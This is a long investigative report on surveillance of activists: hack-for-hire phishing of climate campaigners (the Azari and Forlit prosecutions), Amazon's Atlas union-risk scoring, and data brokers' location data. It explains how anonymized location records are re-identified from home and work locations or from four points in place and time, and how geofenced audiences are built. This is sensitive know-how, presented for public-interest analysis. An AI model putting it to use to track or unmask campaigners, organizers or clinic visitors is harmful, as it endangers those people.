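The best-known document is an email inviting campaigners to a meeting at the Rockefeller Family Fund's office in Manhattan in January 2016. One stated aim was to convince the public that Exxon was a "corrupt institution". *The Wall Street Journal* quoted the email on 13 April, and *The Washington Free Beacon* published a picture of it the next day. Citizen Lab later found that Dark Basin had targeted all but two of the recipients. The email was therefore probably obtained by hacking, but neither newspaper said who had supplied it.

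Exxon's website described the email as a leaked memo until the spring of 2023, and its lawyers cited the meeting in a March 2021 presentation to a Massachusetts judge, according to E&E News. In a 2020 filing, the company cited news coverage of a second memo to argue that the state's attorney general had conspired with private interests. Federal prosecutors wrote that the news stories "appeared designed to undermine the integrity" of the New York and Massachusetts investigations into Exxon.

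It is unclear whether the documents changed the outcome of any case. Exxon won in New York, where the judge found that the attorney general had not proved that the company broke the law. The Massachusetts case was still pending when Azari was sentenced in November 2023.

The campaigners also suffered harms unrelated to the documents. Davies told prosecutors about anxiety, sleeplessness and fear. Peter Frumhoff, then chief climate scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, described a "chilling effect" on his organization's work. Lee Wasserman, the Rockefeller Family Fund's director, told the court that his daughter had been stalked electronically, according to WYSO's *Private detective who led a hacking attack against climate activists* (2023). He also said the campaigners had not been deterred.

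### What Azari's conviction established

Azari, a former police officer, ran a private intelligence firm from his home in Israel. Clients hired him for "projects" that he described as intelligence gathering but that were really hacking campaigns, according to the announcement *Israeli Hacker-For-Hire Sentenced To 80 Months In Prison* by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. One project targeted climate campaigners and another targeted critics of Wirecard. Azari paid several hacking groups, including one in India, to send the phishing emails. The hackers sent him lists tracking their progress against each victim and told him when they had broken into an account.

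US authorities arrested Azari at New York's John F. Kennedy International Airport in September 2019. In April 2022 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit computer hacking, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. In November 2023 a judge sentenced him to 80 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $4,844,968, roughly what clients had paid him over nearly five years.

The conviction established Azari's guilt, but not who hired him to target the campaigners. At his sentencing, Azari said, "You don't know everything." Only one of his clients had been publicly identified by then, a defunct German financial technology company.

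Prosecutors did not name the Indian group in their announcement. The group's targets overlap closely with those of Dark Basin, and E&E News treats the two as one operation. But the link to BellTroX is based on Citizen Lab's research, not Azari's conviction.

### What prosecutors allege about Forlit

Forlit is accused of working one step closer to the client. A grand jury indicted him in November 2022 for conspiracy to commit computer hacking, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and wire fraud. The indictment covers alleged hacking from at least 2012 to 2019 and puts the proceeds at "tens of millions of dollars" (Zraick, 2026, *Suspect in Hacking of Climate Activists Is Extradited to New York*).

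The climate campaign is one part of this. In a London court, a lawyer for the US government said that the lobbying firm was Forlit's client from 2013 to 2018 and that the hacking operation began in late 2015. NPR's *The U.S. is trying to unravel a hacking plot* reports that the lawyer described a "strong circumstantial case" that Forlit gave Azari a list of at least 128 targets. Both men allegedly called the operation "Fox Hunt". Prosecutors say the firm paid Forlit $16 million (John 2025, *Alleged Exxon Hacker-for-Hire Loses Extradition Fight In London Court*).

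Forlit denies this. In a deposition made public in 2022, he said he had "never commissioned hacking and never paid for hacking". He did not agree to cross-examination during the extradition hearings.

The judge in those hearings, John McGarva, wrote that there was evidence of a meeting between Forlit and the lobbying firm on 3 November 2015, of emails between them, and of payments to Forlit "for his actions". McGarva rejected the defense's argument that the case was politically motivated. But he was deciding whether Forlit could be sent to the United States, not whether Forlit was guilty.

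The High Court refused Forlit permission to appeal on 19 March 2026, according to DeSmog's *UK Court Paves Way for Alleged Exxon Hacker-for-Hire's Extradition to U.S*. He arrived in New York in early April, pleaded not guilty and was released on a $1 million bond, according to Clark's *Accused hacker of climate activists extradited to US for trial* (2026). The prosecution then needed an extra month to hand over its 1.5 million documents of evidence, according to Inner City Press' *On Hacker Amit Forlit Linked to Exxon US Gets Discovery Extension* (2026). In mid-October Forlit was still awaiting trial and wearing an ankle monitor in the New York area, according to SEJ's *The Israeli Private Eye at the Heart of a Climate Hacking Scandal* (2026).

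### Who ordered the hacking

US prosecutors have not formally named the lobbying firm or the oil company. They describe the oil company as one of the world's largest, based in Irving, Texas, where ExxonMobil had its headquarters until mid-2023. The affidavit does name the lobbying firm once, apparently by mistake, in a passage about "DCI Group" employees sharing versions of a stolen memo. DCI lobbied for ExxonMobil for about a decade. NPR could not confirm that every reference to the lobbying firm means DCI, although the affidavit mentions only one lobbying firm.

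In a January 2025 filing, Forlit's lawyers wrote that the hacking "is alleged to have been commissioned by DCI Group", which they called a lobbying firm representing ExxonMobil. They were describing the US government's allegation, although some news reports treat the statement as an admission that Forlit hacked for Exxon. The lawyers argued in the same filing that the real purpose of the prosecution was to pursue Exxon.

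Both companies deny involvement. ExxonMobil says it has not been involved in any hacking, is not aware of any, and has no knowledge of Azari. Craig Stevens, a partner at DCI, called the allegations "false and unsubstantiated" and said the US government had not questioned anyone at the firm about the hacking. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that unpublished court documents named a DCI managing partner as the person who commissioned Forlit. The partner has said he did not commission any hacking.

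Prosecutors allege that the lobbying firm chose the targets and paid the investigator. They allege that the oil company wanted to discredit its opponents, received documents and used the resulting articles, but this does not show that it knew about the hacking. NPR found no sign that the Justice Department had investigated ExxonMobil in this case. The Union of Concerned Scientists, one of the targeted organizations, says court documents and reporting suggest that the government has evidence that ExxonMobil indirectly paid for the scheme. Wasserman says that someone was trying to help Exxon, but does not claim that the company knew or approved.

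### What a target cost

The alleged figures give a simple estimate:

**$16 million ÷ 128 targets = $125,000 per target**

This figure is probably too high for the hacking alone. The payments began in 2013, more than two years before the alleged start of the climate operation, and may have covered other work. If the firm paid at a steady rate from the start of 2013 to the end of 2018, it paid about $8.4 million after the November 2015 meeting, or $66,000 per target. The amount per target would be lower still if there were more than 128 targets, which is possible because 128 is a minimum.

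Judging by Azari's accounts, the price appears to be much lower further down the chain. His clients paid about $4.8 million for campaigns with thousands of victims. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, that is about $2,400 per victim. The two figures are not directly comparable because they cover different clients, and one victim might have received a single email while another received a hundred. But the gap suggests that much of what a client pays may go to middlemen rather than to hackers.

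Neither figure is the cost of a successful attack. The Justice Department confirmed that hackers had broken into the accounts of more than 100 victims, but that total is not limited to the 128 people on the alleged list, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

People hacked for private clients before language models could write a convincing email. AI-written phishing could reduce the contractor's labor costs, but a client who wants deniability would still have to pay intermediaries.

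### Prosecution as a control

Criminal cases have been slow, even against the two men whom prosecutors managed to bring to court.

| | Azari | Forlit |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the hacking covered by the case | November 2014 | 2012 (alleged) |
| Arrest | September 2019 | April 2024 |
| Plea | Guilty, April 2022 | Not guilty, April 2026 |
| Position | Sentenced November 2023, released 2025 | Awaiting trial, October 2026 |

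Azari was arrested almost five years after he began hacking and sentenced nine years after he began. In Forlit's case, more than ten years have passed since the climate campaigners received their first phishing emails. His extradition from Britain, a close US ally, took two of those years. Hackers who stay in a country that won't extradite them may never face trial.

In 2015 US prosecutors in California indicted Sumit Gupta, the director of BellTroX, and several American private investigators over a similar hack-for-hire scheme. As of 2020, Citizen Lab knew of no arrest. BellTroX stayed in business, and some of its staff listed "Corporate Espionage" among their activities on LinkedIn. People in private investigation and corporate intelligence had endorsed the company and its staff hundreds of times. The endorsements don't prove that anyone bought hacking, but this openness suggests that the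 2015 charges frightened few people in the industry.

Azari's case is no better evidence of deterrence. The hacking he admitted to continued until the month of his arrest, so earlier indictments had not stopped him. His imprisonment presumably stopped his own business for a time, but there is no count of hack-for-hire attacks before and after his sentence to show whether others quit hacking for hire.

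In Citizen Lab's sample, the phishing of climate campaigners stopped after a reporter asked participants in March 2016 about the January meeting. It resumed in June 2017, after New York's attorney general said there was evidence of potentially false statements by Exxon. The hackers may have paused because the reporter's questions made them fear discovery, or because the client already had what it wanted.

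Prosecutors have not charged any client with hacking the climate campaigners. At a hearing in April 2026, a prosecutor mentioned "individuals above Mr. Forlit" but declined to say whether the government would add defendants. Charging a client is difficult because hiring an investigator is legal and few companies would ask for hacking in writing. Vahid Behzadan, a computer scientist at the University of New Haven, told E&E News that a company can always claim the investigator chose illegal methods without its knowledge.

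Prosecution has therefore raised the expected penalty far more for investigators than for their clients. Azari forfeited his earnings and went to prison, while whoever hired him to target the campaigners has so far faced no criminal penalty. Investigators may charge more to cover the risk, but a client with millions of dollars at stake in a lawsuit may be willing to pay it.

Civil suits have sometimes reached people and firms closer to the clients. Farhad Azima, an American aviation businessman, sued the law firm Dechert, Forlit and others in New York over the hacking of his emails. Dechert agreed to pay him up to $15 million, according to EU Reporter's *Alleged Azima hacker arrested in London* (2024). The settlement is about three times what Azari had to forfeit. In March 2024 an English court also set aside its earlier judgments against Azima because his opponents had obtained them through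 hacking and fraud. But Azima could afford a long legal fight in two countries, and few activists can.

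## What employers' own documents show about tracking union organizers

An employer can usually watch union organizers without hiring a hacker, because it already runs the building, the scanners and the message boards that its workers use. Amazon is the most detailed recent example. In a dispute with Unifor, Canada's largest private-sector union, it had to hand over internal documents about Atlas, a computer model that scores warehouses by how likely their workers are to organize. The documents show that Amazon used software to rank warehouses while its managers looked for influential workers in person, but no ranking of individual organizers has come to light.

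The documents date from 2024 and include more than 100 pages of training for managers in Canada. *How Amazon Busts Unions, In Its Own Words* (Fong, 2026) says they came out in public hearings with no order to seal them. Unifor then gave them to writers who are openly critical of Amazon. *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot union activity*, by the business reporter Sagan (2026), describes the same material in more neutral terms, and the accounts agree on the main points.

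### How Atlas scores a warehouse

Atlas starts with what Amazon calls "hundreds of data points" about each site. According to *Amazon Is Deploying AI to Spy on Its Workers and Bust Unions* (Rosenblum, 2026), these include injuries, staff turnover, completed training, the local minimum wage, the temperature inside and outside the building, and how close the site is to another workplace with union activity.

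The model also uses what workers write. Amazon collects posts from Voice of the Associate, its internal message board, and from outside forums including Reddit. It also asks anyone working at a computer or workstation one question a day, and machine-learning models analyze and summarize the answers. Atlas picks out common phrases and counts the upvotes and other reactions to each comment. Managers can then look more closely at "the worker population driving the discussion", in the documents' words.

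Organizing that managers notice goes into a separate record of "employee relations events", each with a severity score. High-severity events include signing union cards, taking demands to a manager as a group, protesting, calling in sick together and stopping work.

From all this, Atlas calculates a score between 100 and 900 for each site, called the Labor Continuity Score. A low score means that Amazon expects trouble. The company then sorts its sites into five tiers:

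| Tier | What it means | How a site gets there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workers are signing cards or a union is campaigning | Observed activity |
| 2 | High risk of moving to Tier 1 | Score of 200 to 300 |
| 3 | Labor activity is possible | Higher score |
| 4 | Lower risk | Higher score |
| 5 | "No immediate perceived risk" | Highest scores |

The table follows Fong's account, in which the forecast moves sites only between Tiers 2 and 5. Breese (2026), however, says in *Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* that all five tiers are based on the score. No one outside Amazon has published the weights, so it is unclear whether an angry Reddit thread counts for more than a hot warehouse.

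In 2024 Amazon had 16 Tier 1 sites in the United States, Canada and Britain. One was the Coventry warehouse where the British union GMB lost a recognition ballot by 28 votes that July. According to the spreadsheet, the threat at four of the 16 was serious enough to justify sending the "rapid response" team, staff who travel to sites where workers are organizing.

The entries for individual sites are specific. *Amazon's Organizing Map* (Press, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded complaints about shortages of "harnesses, scanners & batteries" at a warehouse in Rock Tavern, New York. In Portland, Oregon, the issue was women's restrooms, and at a site in New Jersey it was noise and the choice of music.

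#### Whether the forecasts work

The documents' forecast for a warehouse in Riverside, California, looks accurate in hindsight. The warehouse had the lowest score of the Tier 2 sites, 223, and its workers have since walked out three times, most recently in September 2026.

A single success is weak evidence of accuracy. A proper test would compare outcomes at all the Tier 2 sites with outcomes at sites in the lower-risk tiers, and Amazon has published no such comparison. Even that test would be hard to interpret, because if Amazon sends managers to a high-risk site and no union drive follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the managers may have prevented a drive.

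The documents describe keyword analysis, automatic summaries and statistical forecasting, which companies could do before the current generation of language models. They do not describe AI agents investigating workers, though Amazon may have changed the system since 2024.

### What the documents show about individuals

The spreadsheet entries quoted by Rosenblum and Press name unions and workers' groups, but not individual workers. For two sites, on Staten Island and in San Bernardino, California, Amazon listed "internal activists" without identifying them.

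Finding those people was partly a job for managers. The training materials tell staff to look for "informal leaders", workers others listen to, and to talk with them often in the hope that they will volunteer useful information. The materials also advise managers not to spend time on employees "who will never change their mind". To follow this advice, a manager has to judge what particular workers think of the union.

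The same training also prohibits managers from threatening or interrogating workers, making them promises, or spying on them. For example, managers who overhear workers planning a union meeting at the local Applebee's should not show up there to eat.

Atlas could still make an organizer easier to find. It can show a manager which building, among hundreds, to look at and which complaint workers there care about most. If only a few people are behind the discussion, the manager may be able to guess who they are. Reddit posts are usually pseudonymous, and matching one to a named worker would take a further step that the documents do not describe.

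Amazon denies that Atlas monitors individuals. A spokesperson told Breese, "This is site/building level activity only," and said the company doesn't track individual employees' opinions, affiliations or union membership. Amazon says it uses the model to learn where workers need more support and to deal with the issues they raise. The published spreadsheets score buildings, which fits the claim of building-level activity, but Amazon's account does not explain the search for informal leaders. Another Amazon spokesperson, Brad Glasser, did not answer Sagan's questions about those parts of the training.

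### Other employers and earlier systems

Atlas is one of several ways employers have tracked organizing since 2020, and some of the others came much closer to tracking individual workers.

Business Insider reported in April 2020 that Whole Foods, the grocery chain Amazon bought in 2017, kept a map rating each of its roughly 500 stores for the risk of unionization. The rating used more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, racial diversity and distance to the nearest union office. Like Atlas, the map ranked workplaces. In a 2020 memo, Amazon proposed software to map about 40 datasets, including union activity at Whole Foods, according to an article available from Rutgers.

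In September 2020 Vice reported that Amazon staff had been monitoring dozens of private Facebook groups belonging to its Flex delivery drivers, looking for plans for strikes or protests, among other things. Amazon said that one team had collected posts from closed groups to support drivers, that this did not meet its standards, and that the practice had stopped. The monitoring was more intrusive than reading a public forum because the drivers had reason to think the company was not in the groups.

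During a union drive at its American facilities, the meal-kit company HelloFresh monitored social media for posts about unionizing, Vice reported in November 2021. Many vendors sell software that searches social media for a brand's name, so a company can do this without engineers like Amazon's.

The closest parallel to the British construction blacklist is a set of leaked files from IRI Consultants, a firm that American employers hire during union campaigns. According to a Vice report from January 2021, the consultants scored named hospital employees before a union election and recorded details such as temperament, family background, finances and health problems. They had to gather this information worker by worker, much as Ian Kerr had done for his card index.

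It is unclear how much any of these systems cost. Building a model like Atlas requires data and staff that few employers have, but once it is built, scoring one more warehouse probably costs little. James McParland spent more than two years among the Pennsylvania miners to learn what they were planning, whereas Amazon's workers type many of their complaints into a company system.

#### How employers use the information

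Surveillance is only one use of technology against a union drive. Employers in recent American campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University used four tactics:

- Surveillance includes monitoring workers' messages and movements.
- Spacing means keeping workers apart, physically or online, so that they have fewer chances to talk.
- Screaming means flooding workers with the employer's own message through apps, texts and screens.
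- Scabbing means using technology to replace workers who strike. During a 2024 strike by graduate workers at Boston University, a dean suggested that teaching staff could use generative AI for some of the feedback that the strikers normally gave students.

The tactics can support each other. For example, an employer that knows workers' complaints can write more persuasive messages. But this evidence comes from public sources about three unusually prominent campaigns, so it does not show how common the tactics are or how much they affect the results of union votes.

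Teke Wiggin, a sociologist who studied Amazon's campaign against a union in Bessemer, Alabama, found that the company also used ordinary management software against organizers. Wiggin told The American Prospect (2025) that employers were already known to map unionization risk, but that Amazon managers turned the devices that direct daily work into tools of coercion. Warehouse workers can't avoid these devices the way they can avoid Reddit, because a scanner assigns their next task.

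### The case for monitoring

Employers have legitimate reasons to collect some of this information. A company that asks for feedback should read it, and managers ought to know about injuries, heat and broken equipment. When Amazon summarized comments on its message board, it found widespread complaints about rude treatment and favoritism by process assistants, hourly workers who help direct others. A company can use such a finding to treat people better. Employers also have to plan for strikes, which can delay thousands of orders.

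Scoring a building is also less intrusive than keeping a file on each employee, and anyone can read a public forum. In most of North America, employers can legally tell workers that they oppose a union. Amazon says it has followed the law, and Glasser described talking openly and respectfully about unions as "a perfectly legal practice".

This defense is convincing for the monitoring of heat and injuries, but weaker for the scores. An employer can fix the restrooms without working out how close its staff are to forming a union. Atlas treats signing a union card as a high-severity event, although workers have a legal right to do it and it harms no one. According to the documents, the tiers can also inform staffing decisions and help "mitigate risks to Amazon labour structure". Michael Newman, a lawyer at the London firm Leigh Day, told Breese that a scale on which higher scores are "better"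 shows that Amazon thinks unions are bad.

### What US labor law forbids

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects the right of most private-sector workers in the United States to organize. Under the Act, employers may not spy on union activity or give workers the impression that they are doing so. Managers may watch open union activity, as long as they do nothing out of the ordinary. The Act does not cover independent contractors, which is how Amazon classifies its Flex drivers.

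These rules date from a time when employers spied by posting a supervisor outside the union hall, and they are hard to apply to a risk score. In the article available from Rutgers, Wilma Liebman, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the Act, thought that compiling the data for Amazon's 2020 mapping plan was unlikely to be illegal in itself, but that legal problems could arise once employees learned of the surveillance. This gives companies a reason to keep such systems secret.

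Jennifer Abruzzo, then the NLRB's general counsel, tried to close this gap in a memo of 31 October 2022. She proposed that the board consider an employer's electronic monitoring and automated management as a whole. If they would tend to keep a reasonable employee from organizing, the board would presume them illegal unless the employer showed a business need that outweighed workers' rights. Even then, the employer would normally have to tell workers which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the information.

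The proposal never became law because the board did not adopt it. A general counsel decides which cases to bring, but only the board can adopt a new legal test. William Cowen, the acting general counsel after the change of administration, withdrew the memo in February 2025.

In July 2026 two advocacy groups called for similar rules. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power?* (2026), a summary of a white paper written with the National Institute for Workers' Rights, urges the NLRB to presume that the more intrusive kinds of electronic surveillance are illegal and to make employers disclose all workplace surveillance. It also asks the board to treat algorithmic management as an unfair labor practice in itself. This goes further than Abruzzo's test because an employer could not defend the practice by showing a business need. EPIC campaigns for privacy and the institute campaigns for employees, so the paper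 is better evidence of what reformers want than of how common the surveillance is.

One of the paper's suggestions is that organizers use an existing law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, against consultants who help employers defeat unions. The act regulates companies that compile reports on people for employers and others. This approach might work against files like those on the hospital employees, but it would probably not affect Atlas, which Amazon runs itself and which scores buildings.

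Even a worker who wins a case under the National Labor Relations Act gets a limited remedy. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) can order an employer to stop the violation, post a notice, pay lost wages or rehire someone, but it cannot impose a fine. Enforcing an order can also take years. Workers at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse on Staten Island voted for a union in 2022. The NLRB ordered Amazon to bargain with them in April 2026, and Amazon was still refusing in September, according to Fong.

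#### State laws

Some states have added their own rules, mostly about disclosure. Since May 2022, New York has required employers to tell new employees in writing if they monitor email, telephone calls or internet use. The maximum penalty is $500 for a first violation and $3,000 for a third or later one. The requirement covers only employees' use of the employer's systems, so employers would not have to disclose that someone was monitoring Reddit posts.

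Since January 2023, California's privacy law has given employees of larger companies the right to see much of the personal information their employer holds about them. A score assigned to a whole warehouse may not count as personal information. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have restricted the use of automated systems to discipline or fire workers.

About a dozen states have also banned mandatory meetings where employers argue against unions. Those laws limit how an employer can respond to a union drive it knows about, but not how it finds out about one.

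### What happened in British Columbia

The labor board in British Columbia went much further than the NLRB has. Unifor began organizing at YVR2, an Amazon warehouse in Delta, near Vancouver, in June 2023, and the campaign became public that fall. In February 2024 Amazon sent its Rapid Response Team. Managers from elsewhere in Canada and from the United States spoke to workers one-on-one, and absent employees received calls described as "wellness checks". The board later found that the union campaign was one reason for sending the team, and that the real purpose of the calls was to tell absent employees about the campaign. Amazon said the team had come to find and fix problems at work.

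Delta was a Tier 1 site in the 2024 documents. Atlas may have influenced the decision to send the team, but the campaign was already public, so Amazon did not need a forecast to know about it.

Unifor applied to represent the workers in April 2024, withdrew the application six days later and applied again on 21 May. A union in British Columbia needs signed cards from 45% of employees to get a vote, according to heise online's *Canadian Labor Department strongly criticizes Amazon.com*. Amazon responded by hiring people it did not need. Managers discussed sending another 400,000 items through the warehouse, which would justify about 50 new hires. In a warehouse with 800 employees, the union would need 360 cards, or 383 after 50 more hires.

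#### Certification as a remedy

On 10 July 2025 the board certified Unifor without a vote, according to Phan Nay (2025), *Amazon Workers Win a Union as Company's Tactics Slammed*. It concluded that Amazon's "lengthy and pervasive anti-union campaign" had made it impossible for a vote to show what the workers wanted. The board has used this remedy only a handful of times in the past decade, according to Mach (2025), *BC labour board's certification of Amazon union represents rare move for province*. It decided that no milder remedy would repair the damage or deter Amazon enough.

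Amazon asked the board to reconsider. A panel refused in August, finding that the company had made "a deliberate decision" to dilute support for the union, according to iNFOnews' *Amazon's bid to overturn B.C. labour ruling on workers' unionization rejected*. The Logic (2025) reported that by October Amazon had taken the case to the Supreme Court of British Columbia.

#### A second violation and the order to arbitrate

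Amazon broke the law again after the certification. In 2025 it raised pay at its other sites in the Vancouver area but not at YVR2, the only one with a union. On 13 February 2026, the B.C. Labour Relations Board ruled for the union in *Amazon Canada Fulfillment Services, ULC -and- Unifor, Local 114* (2026). The board found that Amazon had breached section 45(1)(b) of the province's Labour Relations Code, according to HRD's *B.C. labour board slams Amazon over wage freeze at unionized warehouse*. Amazon has since raised the YVR2 workers' pay.

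Contract talks began in late 2025 and also went badly. Amazon wanted the union to accept its current policies on productivity, quality and attendance as reasonable, but Amazon would keep the right to change them to match its non-union sites. A mediator wrote in June 2026 that this proposal "neuters the union from any input", and criticized Amazon for taking so long to make a wage offer.

On 4 August the board ordered binding arbitration, in which an outsider sets the terms of the contract, and took away Amazon's right to lock workers out. Amazon had argued that it was simply bargaining hard and that losing the lockout would violate its freedom of expression. Associate chair Andres Barker rejected both arguments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *BC labour board strips Amazon of lockout right*. He also said that arbitration should not automatically follow when the board certifies a union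 as a remedy.

The arbitrator set a three-year contract on 13 November 2026. It covers 800 workers and raises hourly pay to $29 by the end of the term, according to Unifor's *Amazon workers in Delta win first union contract in North America* (2026). Amazon has promised to fight the contract, according to ABC News' *Amazon vows to fight the company's first North American union contract* (2026).

The workers could still lose the contract. Some employees have applied to remove Unifor, and the board held a vote but sealed the ballot box while it considered whether Amazon's illegal conduct had tainted the application. Labor-law professor Doorey writes in *The Odyssey* that the contract becomes void if the vote counts and the union loses. Amazon could also close the warehouse, though Doorey says that closing it to avoid a union contract would be illegal. In January 2025 Amazon announced that it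 would close all its warehouses in Quebec, where workers at one site had unionized, and gave cost as the reason.

#### Whether the orders limited surveillance

The board's orders addressed Amazon's response to the union drive, but not its monitoring system. They gave workers a union, a pay increase and a contract. Some of the conduct the board condemned, including one-on-one meetings and closer supervision, involved watching workers. But none of the three main orders required Amazon to stop scoring its warehouses or collecting workers' posts, and Unifor's list of gains in the contract includes no limit on monitoring.

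In May 2026 the board decided that Unifor could not use the training documents as evidence, because the union's complaints had not mentioned training. Unifor had argued that the documents could help show whether Amazon acted out of hostility to the union. The board did not rule on whether Atlas is legal.

The orders may still make this kind of surveillance less useful, because an employer that learns about a union drive early and acts on the information illegally can face certification without a vote. But the penalty was slow. Almost two and a half years passed between Unifor's second application and the contract, and by then Amazon had violated the law again. A company with hundreds of warehouses might accept a union at one of them if the same methods keep unions out of the rest.

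Unions elsewhere may benefit more from the documents than from the orders. Garfield Hylton, a GMB member at the Coventry warehouse, learned about Atlas from the union in 2026. Press has suggested that the Teamsters, who are trying to organize Amazon's American warehouses, study the company's list of high-risk sites.

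## What data-broker cases show about finding and following people

An employer's scanners and message boards mostly record what workers do on the job, while data brokers sell information about where people go the rest of the time. Buyers need no connection to the people they follow. Official documents describe an anti-abortion group that used such data to send ads to clinic visitors, and a broker that tried to track union organizers. In the most violent case, a man who attacked two Minnesota politicians and their families found their homes through people-search sites.

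### How a location record gets from an app to a buyer

Suppose someone opens a free weather app that has permission to use the phone's location. The app contains a software development kit, which is ready-made code from an outside company. This code sends the phone's location and advertising identifier to an advertising exchange, which passes them to the bidders in its real-time auction.

In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, issued a complaint against Mobilewalla, a data broker near Atlanta. *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc* alleges that the company kept the data from advertising auctions it lost, although the exchanges' terms forbade this. According to the FTC's announcement of the case, Mobilewalla collected more than 500 million advertising identifiers paired with precise locations between January 2018 and June 2020. The company estimated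 that about 60% of its consumer data in that period came from the exchanges. FTC staff have noted experts' warnings that few if any technical controls stop losing bidders from keeping the data they receive.

A typical record holds the phone's advertising identifier, a latitude and longitude, the time and the name of the app, but not the owner's name.

Location data can also reach brokers outside the auction, when code in an app sends it straight to a company that combines data from many apps and sells the result. Mobilewalla also bought from such companies and relied on them to get phone owners' consent. Some suppliers drew on thousands of apps, but the FTC alleges that Mobilewalla typically checked the privacy disclosures of only three to five. An employee wrote "This deal is dead" when a prospective client wanted specific consent from American consumers.

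Brokers sell the data in two main forms, raw location data and audience segments. Raw location data lets a buyer follow each phone from place to place. An audience segment, such as "Young Mothers", is a list of advertising identifiers whose owners seem to share a trait, and it is used mainly to show them ads. A broker can build a segment by drawing a boundary on a map, called a geofence, and selecting every phone that has been inside it. A broker that keeps old records can draw the boundary years after the event. Mobilewalla advertised more than five years of stored data and marketed its ability to tell whether someone had attended a political rally during that time.

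### Why removing the name does not hide the person

Few people share both a home and a workplace with anyone else. Imagine a city of a million people in which 200 live in a certain apartment building and 300 work at a certain warehouse. If where people lived had nothing to do with where they worked, the expected number who did both would be:

**200 × 300 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.06**

A phone that is in the building at night and at the warehouse during the day therefore probably belongs to the one resident who works there. In reality, more of the building's residents would work at the warehouse than in this invented example, because people tend to live near their jobs.

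In *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?*, Mishra, Cunche and Arcolezi (2025) measured how many of 100,000 phone users in Japan had a unique pair of home and work locations. They divided the map into squares about 500 meters wide and treated the square where a phone appeared most often between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. as its owner's home, and the square where it appeared most often between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. as the workplace. About 68% of users had a pair that nobody else in the data shared. Adding one more place that the person often visited raised the share to about 91%.

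The publisher of the Japanese data had hidden the city and the dates. The researchers identified the city as Nagoya by matching phone density to its population map, and worked out the dates by matching unusually quiet days to public holidays and a typhoon in autumn 2019. They did not try to name anyone.

A buyer of location data can single out a person without knowing their home or workplace. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile-phone data on 1.5 million people, with each location given only to the nearest antenna and hour. Four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of them. Making the data coarser helped little. Uniqueness fell roughly with the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would make people only about a fifth less unique.

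Singling someone out means that only one phone in the data was at all four places at those times. This does not supply a name, but a buyer following a known campaigner already has it. A speech at a rally, a court hearing, a press conference and a public meeting would supply the four points, and the matching phone's record would show where else the campaigner had been. To identify an unknown organizer, the buyer would start with a phone's home and workplace and use them to find a name.

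#### Whether larger datasets hide people

The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam argued that such findings depend on small datasets, because a larger dataset is more likely to include people who share the same location points. He estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of around 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) tested the method on real records in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*. From a sample of 200,000 people, the method gave an estimate of 30% for the share of a million people whom two points would single out, but the actual figure was about 70%.

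Their own model estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million people. They could prove only that four points would single out at least 22%, and five points at least 87%. Being one of many people in a dataset therefore seems to offer little protection. However, brokers' data may have larger gaps than phone companies' records, because a phone may appear only when its owner uses certain apps. A buyer might know four places the target visited and find the phone recorded at only two of them.

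*Establishing validated standards for Home and Work location Detection* (2025) tested an algorithm on more than 5,100 people from over 80 countries. The algorithm found homes with up to 97% accuracy and workplaces with up to 88%. A simple day-and-night rule like the one for the Japanese data would make more mistakes with night-shift workers, because it could mistake their homes for their workplaces.

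### Who used location data against whom

The main cases differ in who used the data and in how much anyone has proved.

| Targets | User of the data | Data | Use | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors to Planned Parenthood clinics, 2019–2022 | Anti-abortion group, through an ad agency | Near Intelligence's location data | Sending ads | Company officials' answers to a senator's staff |
| Racial-justice protesters, 2020 | Mobilewalla itself | Phone locations | Publishing statistics | FTC complaint |
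| Catholic priest, 2021 | Catholic news site | Dating-app and location records | Exposing him by name | Published article, FTC complaint |
| Union organizers, date not given | Mobilewalla, for an unknown client or none | Phone locations around a workplace | Attempted tracking | FTC complaint |
| Minnesota legislators, 2025 | The killer | People-search sites | Finding their homes | Guilty plea |

#### The clinic visitors

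The anti-abortion group Wisconsin Right to Life set up a nonprofit called the Veritas Society, which paid an advertising agency, Recrue Media, to reach people who had been to reproductive-health clinics. After *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the campaign, US senator Ron Wyden's staff questioned the companies involved. Wyden (2024) set out their answers in a letter to two federal regulators.

Employees of the agency Recrue used the website of Near Intelligence, a location-data broker, to draw a line around each clinic's building and parking lot. Steven Bogue, the agency's co-founder, said it had targeted people who visited 600 Planned Parenthood locations. Near's chief privacy officer confirmed that until the summer of 2022 the company had no technical controls to stop clients from choosing such places. Until June 2023, some of the American location data Near sold came from the advertising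 exchanges OpenX and Smaato.

The Veritas Society said on its website that in 2020 it delivered 14.3 million ads in Wisconsin alone. One person may have seen the same ad dozens of times, and the number of people the campaign reached is unknown.

The group could reach these visitors on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat without learning who they were, and there is no evidence that it identified them. Most were presumably patients rather than activists, but a boundary around a clinic and its parking lot would also include staff and volunteers.

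Near also sold location data to defense contractors, which resold it to US military and intelligence agencies, while for years Near said on its website that it did not sell to governments.

#### The protesters

In June 2020 Mobilewalla published a report on people who had protested after the death of George Floyd. It gave overall figures on their race and gender and on whether they came from the city where they protested. The FTC alleges that the company estimated race by looking at where each phone's owner had worshipped. An employee explained in an email that "African-American churches indicate you are likely black".

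The report did not name any protesters, and no one has shown that it led to any of them being harmed. But to produce it, Mobilewalla had to trace individual phones from the protests to other places. On other occasions, the company drew geofences around polling places and state capitols, and it often worked out the home addresses of people inside them from where they spent their evenings. The FTC also alleges that Mobilewalla sold or transferred segments for purposes including targeting people who took part in rallies and protests. Mobilewalla settled the case, so no court has tested these allegations.

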